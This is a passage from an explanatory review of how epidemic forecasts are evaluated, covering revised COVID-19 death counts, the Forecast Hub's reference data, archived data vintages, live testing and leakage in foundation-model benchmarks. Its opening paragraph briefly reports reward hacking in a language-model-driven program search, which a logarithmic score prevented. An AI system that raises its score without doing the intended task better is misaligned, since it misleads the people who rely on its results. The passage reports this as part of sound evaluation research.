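The choice of scale also affected the search for programs. In further tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that optimizing a logarithmic score prevented reward hacking, in which a system improves its score without doing the intended task better. Better language models also make the search more powerful. On an influenza task with 128 programs per search, the best validation score (lower is better) fell from 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the validation data contain later revisions, a more powerful search may also exploit them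 more effectively.

### Scoring forecasts too soon

A live test prevents leakage into the forecasts, but scoring them as soon as the first counts appear can make models look too accurate. In a study of revisions to COVID-19 death counts, Kamarthi and colleagues scored leading models from the Forecast Hub against both the first published counts and the final ones. The mean absolute error was 9.6 deaths lower on average with the first published counts.

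Models trained on incomplete counts probably learn to predict incomplete counts. Suppose a state first reports 90 deaths for a week and later raises the figure to 100. If Model A forecasts 92 and Model B forecasts 99, Model A has the smaller error against the first report but the larger error against the revised count.

| | Forecast | Error against first count (90) | Error against final count (100) |
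|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 2 | 8 |
| Model B | 99 | 9 | 1 |

A weekly leaderboard would rank Model A first until the revision arrived. If Model B's developers adjusted it to improve its rank, they would make its forecasts of the final count worse.

Revisions affected models differently. YYG, the model trained only on deaths, did better where revisions were larger. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a leaderboard by adding the same amount to every model's error.

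Kamarthi and colleagues instead treat the first published count as a forecast of the final one and use Back2Future to correct it. Scoring the models against these corrected counts reduced the average gap from 9.6 to 4.4 deaths. Evaluators can therefore rank the models better without waiting weeks for the revisions, but nearly half of the gap remains. The gap in individual states is less clear, because the paper gives the original figure for Texas as 22.6 deaths in one place and 10.8 in another.

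### How the Forecast Hub chose its reference counts

The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub announced in advance that it would score death forecasts against the Johns Hopkins data, and it encouraged teams to train on the same source. This prevented anyone from choosing the most favorable source after seeing the results. It also meant that a team could score well by predicting both the epidemic and Johns Hopkins' reporting habits.

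Cramer and colleagues evaluated 79 weeks of forecasts against the version of the data from 16 November 2021. They left out counts first published in the two weeks before that date, because those were the most likely to change. Two weeks may be slightly too short, since Kamarthi and colleagues found that death counts took about three weeks to settle on average.

Using one version of the data for the whole period also means that states had more time to correct early counts than late ones. They had about a year and a half to correct their counts for May 2020, but only a few weeks for late October 2021. The scores for early forecasts therefore reflect more revisions than the scores for late ones.

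Cramer and colleagues did not score forecasts for weeks with a negative number of reported deaths, which occurred 11 times. In a separate analysis of individual waves, they excluded states that had substantially revised their death counts after the initial report. The main rankings stayed much the same when they left out outlying or revised counts, so these choices probably had little effect on which models ranked highest.

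Aygün and colleagues replaced missing admission counts with zeros so that ERA's programs would run. A state that reported nothing then looked the same in the data as a state with no COVID-19 patients.

### Archived vintages and live tests

Researchers can test a model on a past season without leakage if someone saved the data as they stood each week. Suppose hospitals in a state first report 150 admissions for the week ending 21 December, and later raise the figure twice:

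| Published count for that week | Current version from | Until |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27 December | 2 January |
| 190 | 3 January | 9 January |
| 200 | 10 January | Still current |

A model tested as if the date were 28 December should receive only the count of 150, and one tested as if it were 4 January only the count of 190. The same rule applies to training labels, so a researcher training on final counts has to leave this week out until 10 January, when the count of 200 appears. Model selection needs the same care, because choosing a model by its accuracy on revised counts also uses later information.

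Every input also needs its own archive, because using archived deaths with revised inputs would leave much of the leakage in place. Many places and signals have no archive. Plank and colleagues, for example, had only one version of New Zealand's data from before the 2025 season.

Researchers should also score forecasts against a fixed version of the counts and name that version. Otherwise, someone who repeats the test a year later may get different scores for the same forecasts. The Back2Future paper gives the second week of February 2021 as the date of its final counts but reports results up to June 2021, so readers cannot tell which version the researchers used to score the later forecasts.

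Bracher and Funk recommend testing in live hubs wherever possible. A live test also prevents less obvious leakage, such as a researcher choosing a method because they remember when the last wave peaked. It still requires some trust in the teams. Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 230 arrived or were changed more than a day after the deadline. The teams said they were correcting coding mistakes and had used only data available before the deadline.

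The main drawback of live testing is that it is slow. A team that changes its model in April may have to wait until the next winter to find out whether the change helped. ERA needs a score for each of its 2,000 programs before it can choose one, so it has to use past data. A sensible procedure is to develop and select models on archived vintages, then test the chosen model live.

### Benchmarks for foundation models

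Time-series foundation models make these precautions more important. Their developers train them on large collections of data from many fields so they can forecast a new series with little or no further training. If the collection includes the final counts of last winter's hospital admissions, any test on that winter will score the model against data it was trained on, even if the test uses archived inputs.

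Such overlap has already affected GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark with 28 datasets from seven fields. According to Aygün and colleagues, its organizers changed their definition of "zero-shot" forecasting in August 2025 because test data had leaked widely into the training data of foundation models. The new definition addresses this overlap but not revisions, so a model could meet it and still receive revised inputs that no forecaster had at the time.

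Bracher and Funk find that retrospective epidemic forecasting studies using the hubs' archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data available on each forecast date. Many use final data and only mention this as a limitation. Bracher and Funk's example is a May 2026 benchmark by Wang, Li and Perra, which compares methods from naive forecasts to foundation models. They also list the simulation-trained networks of Dudley and colleagues among recent AI studies that use the hubs as a test case, but do not examine which versions of the data that study used.

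Tools for better tests are at an early stage. Bracher and Funk point to EpiBenchmark, whose first version (0.0.1) appeared in 2026. It downloads archived counts and freezes them so that other researchers can reproduce the scores.

Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, proposes a foundation model that predicts both the first published value for each period and the value available a fixed number of days later. The fixed delay gives every label the same age, unlike the single cut-off date that the Forecast Hub evaluation used. The model would also estimate how the two values are related, so a user could see how large a revision to expect.

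Ahmed plans to compare this model with Chronos-2, a foundation model, using an archive of past versions of US economic data. Ahmed also plans to check separately whether the test data were in the training data. The software has 31 automated tests, but Ahmed has not yet run the comparison on real data.
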